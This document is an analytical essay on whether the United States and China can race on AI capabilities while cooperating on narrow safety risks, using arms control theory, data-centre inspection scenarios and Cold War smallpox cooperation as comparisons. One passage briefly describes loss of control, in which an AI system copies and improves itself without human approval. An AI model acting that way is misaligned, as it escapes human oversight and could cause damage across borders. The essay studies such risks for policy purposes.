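# Competing on AI capabilities while cooperating on safety with rival powers

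## What the strategy is and what it needs to work

Competing on artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities while cooperating on safety is a strategy for rival powers, above all the United States and China. Each tries to build more capable AI than the other, while the two governments work together against a short list of dangers that would hurt them both. The cooperation covers only these named dangers, and neither government promises to slow or cap its development of AI.

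Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, made the case for the strategy in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview from shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Terrorists and criminals could use strong AI models to attack either country, and the US and China build the strongest models. Chan argued that the two countries can therefore work together to reduce the danger, without broad trust and while competing as hard as before. Most of the disagreement about the strategy is over whether they can cooperate while still competing that hard.

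One alternative is to race without cooperating at all, with each government handling AI dangers at home and telling its rival nothing. People who lean this way see a national security risk in almost any joint work on AI. They reason that if a safety technique is worth having, it shouldn't be given to an opponent.

Mutual restraint on capabilities is a different strategy, in which both sides promise to stop, slow down or stay under some limit on what they build. These promises restrict the competition itself, so each side has a strong motive to cheat and needs a way to detect cheating by the other. Chan judged that neither government was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI capabilities for now.

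Full joint development would go further still, with the rivals building the systems together and sharing the result. States have done this with other technologies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project (which it says is nine years behind schedule), both too expensive or too difficult for any one country. That motive is weak for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because both countries already develop them separately and want to be first.

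### Bessent's speech

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out the mixed strategy in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, a week before he joined Trump for a summit with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said that the United States had begun a dialogue with China on "superintelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also expected them to set up an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious incident involving its models.

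Nothing on that list slows anyone down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences. He described the task as reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

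Bessent had been blunter earlier in the year. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These statements are consistent with the speech. Someone who thinks losing the race is the worst possible outcome can still want a way to talk to the other side, but he will refuse to give up any of his lead to get it.

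In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same evening for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. They reported the cooperative half of the policy, the new dialogue to guard against shared risks, but left out the warning about illusions.

### The dangers on the list

The cooperation usually covers four dangers. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. For example, a terrorist group might get a model's help in developing a biological weapon. If Chinese models refuse such requests and American ones comply, or the reverse, the group will use the laxer model. Hass and Chan call this "safety arbitrage". Chan proposes common nonbinding safeguards and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people tried and the patterns in their behaviour.

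Accidents are another shared risk. They include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop. Bucknall and colleagues use the example of a system that copies and improves itself without human approval. Such a system could do damage well outside the country that built it, so a government has reason to care about its rival's accidents as well as its own.

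Another concern is nuclear command and control, the chain of people and machines through which leaders order a nuclear strike. An AI system could, for instance, misread warning data and start a launch that no person decided on. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a wider understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

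The vaguest item is the agreed catastrophic threshold, a line that both governments consider too dangerous for any AI system to cross. For example, they might agree that no developer may release a model that can give working instructions for a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably block them. Judging by public statements, Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on such a line. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported the exchange, citing Reuters.

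Thresholds also make this strategy harder to distinguish from mutual restraint. A rule about what a developer must do before releasing a model may cause some delay, but it mostly leaves the two powers free to compete. If the rule instead limits what anyone may build, it is a cap on capability, even if the two governments call it something else.

### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that the parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide the development and use of AI for good, without committing to any joint work. Collaboration means pursuing a goal jointly, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes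 (government bodies that test AI models) did when they ran a joint safety research and testing exercise. They note that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful because collaboration usually gives a partner a much closer look at one's people, methods and models.

The United States and Britain are allies, of course. Their exercise shows what collaboration is, and is no evidence that rivals would attempt it.

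Bessent's dialogue is mostly coordination. Each government can keep human judgment in command at home without the other's involvement. The incident channel needs a shared line and some agreement on what counts as serious, but very little shared science. The exchange of testing practices may or may not count as coordination, depending on whether officials share general principles or actual tests. Some proposals go well beyond this. Writing in *China Daily*, Daniel Castro argued for joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses). According to a summary by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, he said the two countries could do all this without shared laws or aligned regulations. He is probably right about the laws, but joint research is a much bigger step than a hotline.

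### How close the rivals stand

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said American AI was three to six months ahead of China's and dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up quickly, the Miami Herald reported. He sees a far larger gap in chips. In November he said that Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply were "probably many years behind", and that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. These estimates come from one official with a policy to defend, so they are only a rough indication. If his estimate for models is about right, China's models are strong enough for their failures and leaks to be a real danger to Americans, and a careless exchange of research could eliminate the American lead.

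### Four conditions

Whether the strategy is a good idea depends on four conditions:

1. The rivals share an interest in avoiding the danger.
2. The safety work is separable from capability, so that one side can share it without giving the other more capable AI.
3. The talks have insulation from the rivalry: they keep going when the rest of the relationship gets worse.
4. The cooperation lowers total risk, and does not merely license both sides to race faster.

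Rivals' interests vary with the danger, and some safety research is easier to separate from capabilities work than other safety research. The strategy could therefore be sound for nuclear launch but unsound for sharing alignment research, which is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

The two governments' public statements about their shared interest match fairly well. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. But each side must also want to avoid the danger more than it wants the advantage it could gain by running the risk, and that is a harder requirement to meet. Hass and Chan write that both countries may feel pressure to put AI into their armed forces as fast as possible,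 at the expense of safety precautions and human oversight, even though both would be worse off. And if "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory, the shared interest extends only to precautions that sacrifice little advantage in the race.

Some precautions require little sacrifice. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The case therefore also met the condition of separability.

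In AI research, safety is often harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, counts as a safety technique, but it also improves the model's performance. Such a side effect is called a capability externality, and it can harm a government that shares research in two ways. The work may advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do, including dangerous things, or it may help the trailing side catch up. A country with a narrow lead will worry most about its rival catching up. Sharing safety work can also reveal secrets that have little to do with AI capability. Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon involves sensitive knowledge about those weapons, which a foreign partner could learn from the test. This makes the exchange of testing practices one of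 the harder items in Bessent's speech to carry out safely.

Events in the month of the speech were a small test of whether safety cooperation could be insulated from competition. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi still met, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then said on television that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

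The two tracks survived one bad week, which is encouraging, but they seem to have survived because of the rapport between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and Trump has two years left in office. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* describes an earlier interview in which Bessent said he did not think there would be any talks with China on AI if China were leading. If he meant it, the dialogue also depends on who is ahead, and both governments would be most nervous and most in need of a working channel if that changed.

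The condition on total risk is the easiest to overlook, because the cooperation can do everything its designers hoped for and still fail it. Suppose that each step in the race (each new frontier model, say) carries a small chance $r$ of catastrophe, and that the two countries together take $n$ such steps a year. The yearly risk is then roughly $rn$. Cooperation makes each step safer and brings $r$ down to $r'$. If both governments feel safer and speed up, $n$ rises to $n'$. The world is better off only if

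$$r'n' < rn, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{n'}{n} < \frac{r}{r'}.$$

If cooperation halves the risk of each step in AI development but rivals take twice as many steps in the same time, the safety gain is lost. Taking more risk because a safety device has made each risk smaller is called risk compensation. Nobody can directly measure the risk per step or the number of steps to check for it.

Judging the cooperation also means comparing it with what the governments would have done without it. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He might have raced just as fast without the channel, in which case it is an improvement. But if the channel made it easier for him to turn down guardrails he would otherwise have accepted, the loss of those guardrails counts against it.

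## Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Around 1960, long before the AI race, several American strategists argued that the United States could keep arming against the Soviet Union while cooperating with it to make nuclear war less likely. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out the standard version of this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it happens, or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It covers both treaties that cut weapons and understandings about where bombers may fly.

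Most advocates of disarmament in the 1950s saw it as separate from military policy. They expected weapons cuts either to follow better relations with Moscow or to produce them. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who claimed common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism. Even hard-line cold warriors accepted that the two countries could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin went further and claimed that rivals have major reasons to cooperate on military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They wrote that the military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009).

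Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, listed interests that the two sides shared. If striking first brings a big advantage, each side has a reason to strike in a crisis, so both gain when that advantage shrinks. Both want to avoid a war started by a false alarm or provoked by a third party. Both may also save money by not buying weapons that cancel each other out. These shared interests don't depend on trust, and Schelling thought the two sides might even have to admit their distrust before they could reach a real understanding. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other kept the peace by exchanging hostages and even spies.

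Cooperation of this kind doesn't have to reduce arms. A missile on a submarine is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so its owner has less need to fire in a hurry. Someone who cares about preventing war might therefore want both sides to have more such submarines. Schelling accepted that arms control could cost more than it saved. The case for narrow cooperation on AI comes from this argument, and the complaint that such cooperation slows nobody down would apply equally to much of what Schelling proposed.

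He also expected many agreements to be tacit. American and Soviet bombers already kept to certain lines on patrol without any treaty, and each side watched whether the other did the same. Such limits work best when they are simple. Two rivals can hold to "no nuclear weapons" in a small war much more easily than to "none above a certain size", because any use is an obvious breach. Among the AI proposals, a rule that people decide on nuclear launches is simple in this way, unlike a limit on how capable a model may be.

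However, Colin Gray, a British-born strategist and lifelong critic of arms control, argued that too stable a nuclear balance would be bad for the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe. A threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe if both sides know that neither would start a nuclear war. Jervis replied that leaders can't count on being able to keep a small war from growing. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to let continue.

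### Two kinds of bargain

Whether two rivals keep a promise depends partly on what each would do if it were sure the other would keep it. Game theorists distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game by how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival keeps the deal | best | second |
| Both keep the deal | second | best |
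| Both cheat | third | third |
| It keeps the deal and the rival cheats | worst | worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cheat, although both would prefer that they both kept the deal. A promise to delay the next frontier model by six months probably has this structure, because each government would gain most by going ahead while the other waited.

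In an assurance game, a side cheats only because it expects the other to cheat. The surprise attack that worried Schelling is an example. Two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war, because each would rather strike first than wait to be attacked. Reliable information about the rival's intentions can then be enough to keep the peace. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival does intend to cheat, so the deal needs some kind of penalty for cheating.

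The same AI safeguard can fit either game, depending on how much a government fears losing the race. Suppose both countries promise to test whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. If the tests take two weeks and neither leader thinks the delay matters, each prefers that both countries test. But a leader who fears losing the race most of all may prefer to skip the tests and gain two weeks on the other country.

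Repetition can rescue a deal even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each side can observe what the other did. Let $T$ be what a side gets per round when it alone cheats, $R$ when both keep the deal, and $P$ when both cheat. Suppose the rival catches a violation with probability $q$ and then abandons the deal for good. A side values the next round at $\delta$ times the present one, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

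$$T-R \;\le\; \frac{\delta q}{1-\delta}\,(R-P).$$

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss when the deal ends. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and the deal is worth 2 points a round to each side. If cheating brings 6 extra points, the deal holds if the rival catches at least one violation in three. If cheating brings 20, the deal fails even when the rival catches every violation. A government that expects one leap in AI capability to settle the contest for good is in the second situation, because it cares very little about later rounds.

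### The transparency trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom arrange to observe each other closely. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to limit their forces could in principle settle their disputes on the same terms for less money. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect its forces. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask what drawbacks inspection has.

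They model two states with a dispute. State B might arm, and state A worries that it will. A round goes like this:

1. A offers B terms on the dispute, or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
2. B either opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. Investing costs $k$ and produces the new weapons with probability $\lambda$.
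4. A then gets a signal. If B invested, the signal shows it with probability $\tau_c$ when B is closed and with a higher probability, $\tau_o$, when B is open. There are no false alarms.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. A either puts up with this or responds, and both sides bear avoidable costs. In a deal, B stays unarmed and A rewards it with better terms than B's present strength would win. (For AI, the reward might be licences to buy advanced chips.)

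If A relies on its own spies and satellites, the deal is possible when

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k.$$

$S$ is everything A and B save by avoiding an arms race or a war. $W$ is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, and $V$ is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the effort or by seeing the finished weapons. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

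When A's own intelligence is too weak for this, B can open up and let inspectors in. Monitoring must then be good enough to deter B from cheating, which sets a minimum $\underline{\tau}$. But inspectors also learn things that would help A in a conflict, such as where B's bases are weak. Beyond some maximum $\overline{\tau}$, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if

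$$\underline{\tau}\le\overline{\tau}.$$

If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A would learn of cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would without a deal, so it would risk nothing by making one. This is more hopeful than the repeated game above, in which no deal could hold if the prize for cheating was big enough. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume short rounds, in which B can make only modest progress in arming before A can react. Whether that assumption holds for AI depends on how suddenly capabilities jump.

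Their cases fit the model well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers capped the size, tonnage and guns of large warships without any inspectors, because battleships are hard to build in secret. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, since factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

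The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a better inspection method can make a deal possible. Under the treaty, the superpowers gave up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles moved on launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

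Monitoring isn't the only obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two governments have to be open to a deal before it matters whether they can enforce one. Chan judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was open to limits on military AI. Cooperation that doesn't involve such limits needs less monitoring, and some of it needs almost none. If China warns the United States that a model has escaped its developers' control, American officials don't need to inspect anything to benefit from the warning.

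### Inspecting a data centre

A rule on testing would need more checking. Suppose the two countries agree that neither will start a training run above a certain size without declaring it and letting outside experts test the resulting model. Suppose also that each side wants at least a 60 per cent chance of catching an undeclared run. (All the percentages here are invented.)

Satellite photographs of a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines give a rough idea of its size, but they don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If outside observation detects 20 per cent of undeclared training runs, the deal fails without inspections.

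Inspectors with full access to the machines and their records might catch 95 per cent of violations. But they would also see how the developer trains its models and where its network is vulnerable, and they might be able to steal the model. Suppose the host country will accept ordinary inspections only up to the point where they catch 40 per cent of violations, because anything more thorough gives away too much. That is below the minimum the other side needs, so no level of access satisfies both.

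A meter could change this by recording how much computation each job used and reporting only whether the job had passed the agreed size, much as the INF sensor reported only on banned missiles. If such a meter caught 70 per cent of violations and revealed little else, the deal would become possible. Both sides would still have to trust the device, and a developer might get around it by splitting one large run into many small ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party as monitor, which helps only if both rivals trust it to be impartial and competent.

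Large training runs resemble the production of nuclear material, which Coe and Vaynman consider relatively easy to monitor because it is slow and takes place at a few big plants. Adapting a finished AI model to a new purpose is quick and easy to hide, like turning nuclear material into a weapon, so a rule about large training runs is more practical than a rule about how people use the models. However, inspectors at a data centre would also see sensitive secrets, including the training methods and the model that the two countries are racing to develop, whereas the secrets at a missile factory were mostly about other weapons.

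### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray argued that the main problem with arms control, which negotiators worried about verification had missed, is that the hostility that makes states need it also makes it fail. Once relations are friendly enough for an agreement, he thought, the agreement hardly matters. He concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, an admiring account of Gray's work, Payne (2020) adds that Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, came to a similar view. Brown thought that the political relationship had driven the success or failure of arms control much more than arms control had driven the relationship.

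Dodge (2026) updates this case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that the United States keeps to the letter of its treaties, and even to their supposed spirit, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. She argues that unilateral restraint has worked no better, since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and nearly stopped modernising them, and China still went on to launch a major build-up. If she is right, an American government that adopts AI guardrails to set an example shouldn't expect China to follow. Payne wrote the foreword to her study and co-founded the institute that published it, so the two are not independent sources.

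Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That is a surprisingly high number if arms control is impossible between enemies, but Gray could have discounted many of these agreements. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms.

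The INF Treaty is a better test, and it has at least three readings. Jervis notes that unprecedented progress in arms control coincided with unprecedented liberalisation in the Soviet Union, which supports Gray. Vaynman stresses that American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. She thinks this uncertainty helped, because a government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate, but one that has begun to doubt it may take a chance if the monitoring is strict. Coe and Vaynman credit safer inspections. Soviet politics, American beliefs about Soviet intentions and the safety of inspections all changed within a few years, so we can't tell from this treaty which mattered most.

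States also sign arms control agreements out of self-interest. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and finds all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Hostile governments can make deals for such reasons, but a deal that one side signs for advantage doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

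Gray's argument is most convincing when the bargain is a prisoner's dilemma, because hostility raises the value of cheating, and a deal that nobody wants to break probably forbids nothing that anyone wanted to do. In an assurance game, enemies can both want to avoid an accidental war and still blunder into one for lack of information, so an agreement can be both possible and important. Jervis points out that even in the Second World War the two sides refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield. Gray's paradox is therefore a strong argument against expecting the United States and China to cap AI while they are hostile, but a much weaker one against arrangements for warning each other of accidents. The problem of insulation remains, since a government can break off even useful talks in anger.

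### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Arms control theory developed around weapons that governments owned and could count. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply it to AI and acknowledge that it fits poorly. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Several of the differences they discuss between AI and earlier weapons come from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison.

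Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A government that signs an AI agreement must therefore get competing firms to comply. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, private ownership should make inspections somewhat safer, because a company's site usually holds fewer military secrets than a weapons factory. But Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools on frontier models, so this advantage is shrinking.

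AI models are also software, so unlike a destroyed missile, a deleted model may survive as a copy, and no inspector can rule that out. Promises about which models a country possesses are therefore close to worthless. Promises about training are easier to check because training takes hardware, and developers train frontier models in very large data centres. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI advances occur in small laboratories and computing clusters, but this is truer of new methods than of frontier models.

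Limits on AI would also mean giving up more in peacetime. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma: states may want to restrain a costly military competition, but they don't want to give up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A cap on general AI models would deprive hospitals and businesses of useful tools, which a cap on nuclear warheads did not. It would also run into the problem that defeated the interwar talks on aircraft, since a model that plans deliveries for a shop can help to plan supplies for an army.

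Rapid technical change also makes arms control difficult. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a warning satellite that seems harmless one year may help with targeting the next. Between two conferences on banning nuclear tests, someone had found a new way to hide explosions. AI is changing faster than weapons did then. If negotiators define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, developers may learn to get the same abilities from much less.

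The hardest difference to overcome may be that nobody has agreed on what to count in AI. The naval treaties limited tonnage and gun calibre. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Any trained expert could check the reading. No measurement of an AI system shows in advance what harm it could do. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods are not yet mature enough for experts on both sides to accept the results as proof. Chips and electricity are easier to measure, but they only show how much a country could build.

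These differences most weaken agreements that limit what a country may have. Agreements to warn a rival about accidents are less affected, because a warning needs no unit of account and it doesn't matter whether the model that caused the accident can be copied. The promise to keep human judgment in command is partly affected. It is simple enough to be a good tacit rule, but an outsider can't see whether an officer or a program made a decision.

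Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take the lead in developing better verification. They take for granted that arms control reduced the nuclear danger, which Gray and Dodge dispute. Yet Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. For now they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Most of Bessent's list fits that description.

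Their example of military AI arms control, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is odder. Under this proposal, a state that tries to seize sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sabotage is the sort of costly step a state takes when it has no deal. It would also make a deal harder to reach. If each country plans to disable the other's data centres in an emergency, a report on how a data centre works would also help a rival attack it, so the owner has the same reason to keep inspectors out that Saddam had.

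## Cold War cooperation on smallpox and in space

The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated outside arms control. They led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and in 1975 they docked two spacecraft in orbit. People arguing for cooperation with China cite both cases. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, for instance, is the first in a series of case studies in which two Washington think tanks, CSIS and the Brookings Institution, look for lessons for American and Chinese officials.

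### Eradicating smallpox

Smallpox in its most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. Vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America by the mid-twentieth century, but it was still common in South Asia, Indonesia, Brazil and much of Africa. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating the disease worldwide at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO). The Soviet Union had only just rejoined the WHO after years away. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which keeps in hot climates.

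The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back. The country recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Countries free of the disease also had to keep vaccinating people in case it returned, and Zhdanov argued that eradication would be cheaper. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* also describes a political motive. The United States was backing a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no role, and smallpox gave them a chance to take the lead.

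The American delegation showed little enthusiasm. The Assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but set aside no special money for it, and for years one medical officer in Geneva and a handful of field staff ran the programme.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. President Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill, so he announced that the United States would help to end smallpox within a decade. At home, officials could justify such health programmes as anti-communist, and one argued that communism bred best in disease and poverty. The American and Soviet governments therefore joined the smallpox campaign partly to compete for influence.

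The Assembly narrowly approved $2.4 million for 1967, and Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, took charge in Geneva. That year 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox and perhaps 1.5 to 2 million died. WHO had planned on mass vaccination, but its staff soon learned that the disease spread more slowly than most experts had thought. They switched to finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the Assembly endorsed its finding in May 1980.

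The two superpowers gave very different things:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to other countries, 1958–79 | over 1,400 million doses | over 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through WHO, 1967–84 | over 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Recorded value of all gifts, 1967–79 | $8.8 million | $25.0 million |
| Part of that value given to WHO in cash | none | $6.3 million |

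The recorded values make the Soviet contribution look too small. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, explains that WHO's accounts valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, although industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to produce them. At those production costs, the doses the Soviet Union gave directly were worth $42 million to $56 million, though some date from before 1967. The American figure is also too low, because the United States was the largest contributor to WHO's own budget, which paid about a third of the international cost. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) also cautions that insiders wrote the official history and that it favours the years from 1967 over the earlier work. This emphasis would tend to underrate the Soviet Union, which had been giving vaccine since 1958.

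The campaign was cheap. International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to $98 million, and the countries that had smallpox spent about $200 million more, according to the chapter *Lessons and Benefits*. Protecting Americans from a disease their country no longer had cost about $150 million in 1968 alone, six times the recorded American donations to the campaign over 13 years (or nearly five times, using CSIS's total of $32 million). Even so, a strong shared interest did not guarantee that governments would pay, and WHO struggled to raise money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson warned that he couldn't pay for the work there beyond April or May.

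The superpowers mostly coordinated separate efforts against smallpox. The United States took responsibility for western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine to India, Afghanistan, Burma and other countries. They collaborated more closely on the science. Experts from five countries, including both superpowers, wrote a manual for making and testing vaccine, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of specimens from the field.

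Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in Henderson's job. When Henderson asked the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, to keep the vaccine coming, Venediktov told him that the Soviets had checked him out and trusted him. Henderson handled quality problems with Soviet vaccine privately to spare Moscow embarrassment. He remembered Cold War politics intruding only once, when the Soviet co-author of the programme's final report refused to include a quotation from the dissident novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Manela suspects that relations were rougher than Henderson remembered.

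CSIS attributes the success to WHO's role, the self-interest of both superpowers and the freedom of health experts to work without much political interference. WHO was useful partly because it could take credit that neither superpower would have given the other. But it had formally backed eradication for years before much happened. That changed in the mid-1960s, when Washington decided the campaign served its interests. The experts' freedom probably owed a lot to the programme's low profile, since leaders on both sides showed little interest after approving it.

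Neither side had much to gain by cheating. A government that quietly stopped sending vaccine would have saved a little money but prolonged a disease it wanted gone. International commissions visited 63 countries and could ask to see any place or record connected with smallpox. Most governments could accept this monitoring because inspectors looking for smallpox cases would learn little of military value.

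The smallpox campaign continued through the Vietnam War and outlasted détente, the thaw in US-Soviet relations during the 1970s. Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for five months when the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The campaign's success did not visibly help end the rivalry.

### The smallpox weapon

While Soviet factories made vaccine for the campaign, another part of the Soviet state was turning the virus into a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, writes in *Biohazard* that the country built the world's largest biological warfare establishment over the next twenty years. He writes that it stored dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies.

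The quantities are uncertain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas learned far more for their history from interviews, including with former Soviet scientists, than from declassified records, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But few experts doubt that the Soviet smallpox weapon existed. Atlas and Clover's *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* calls its development unquestionable.

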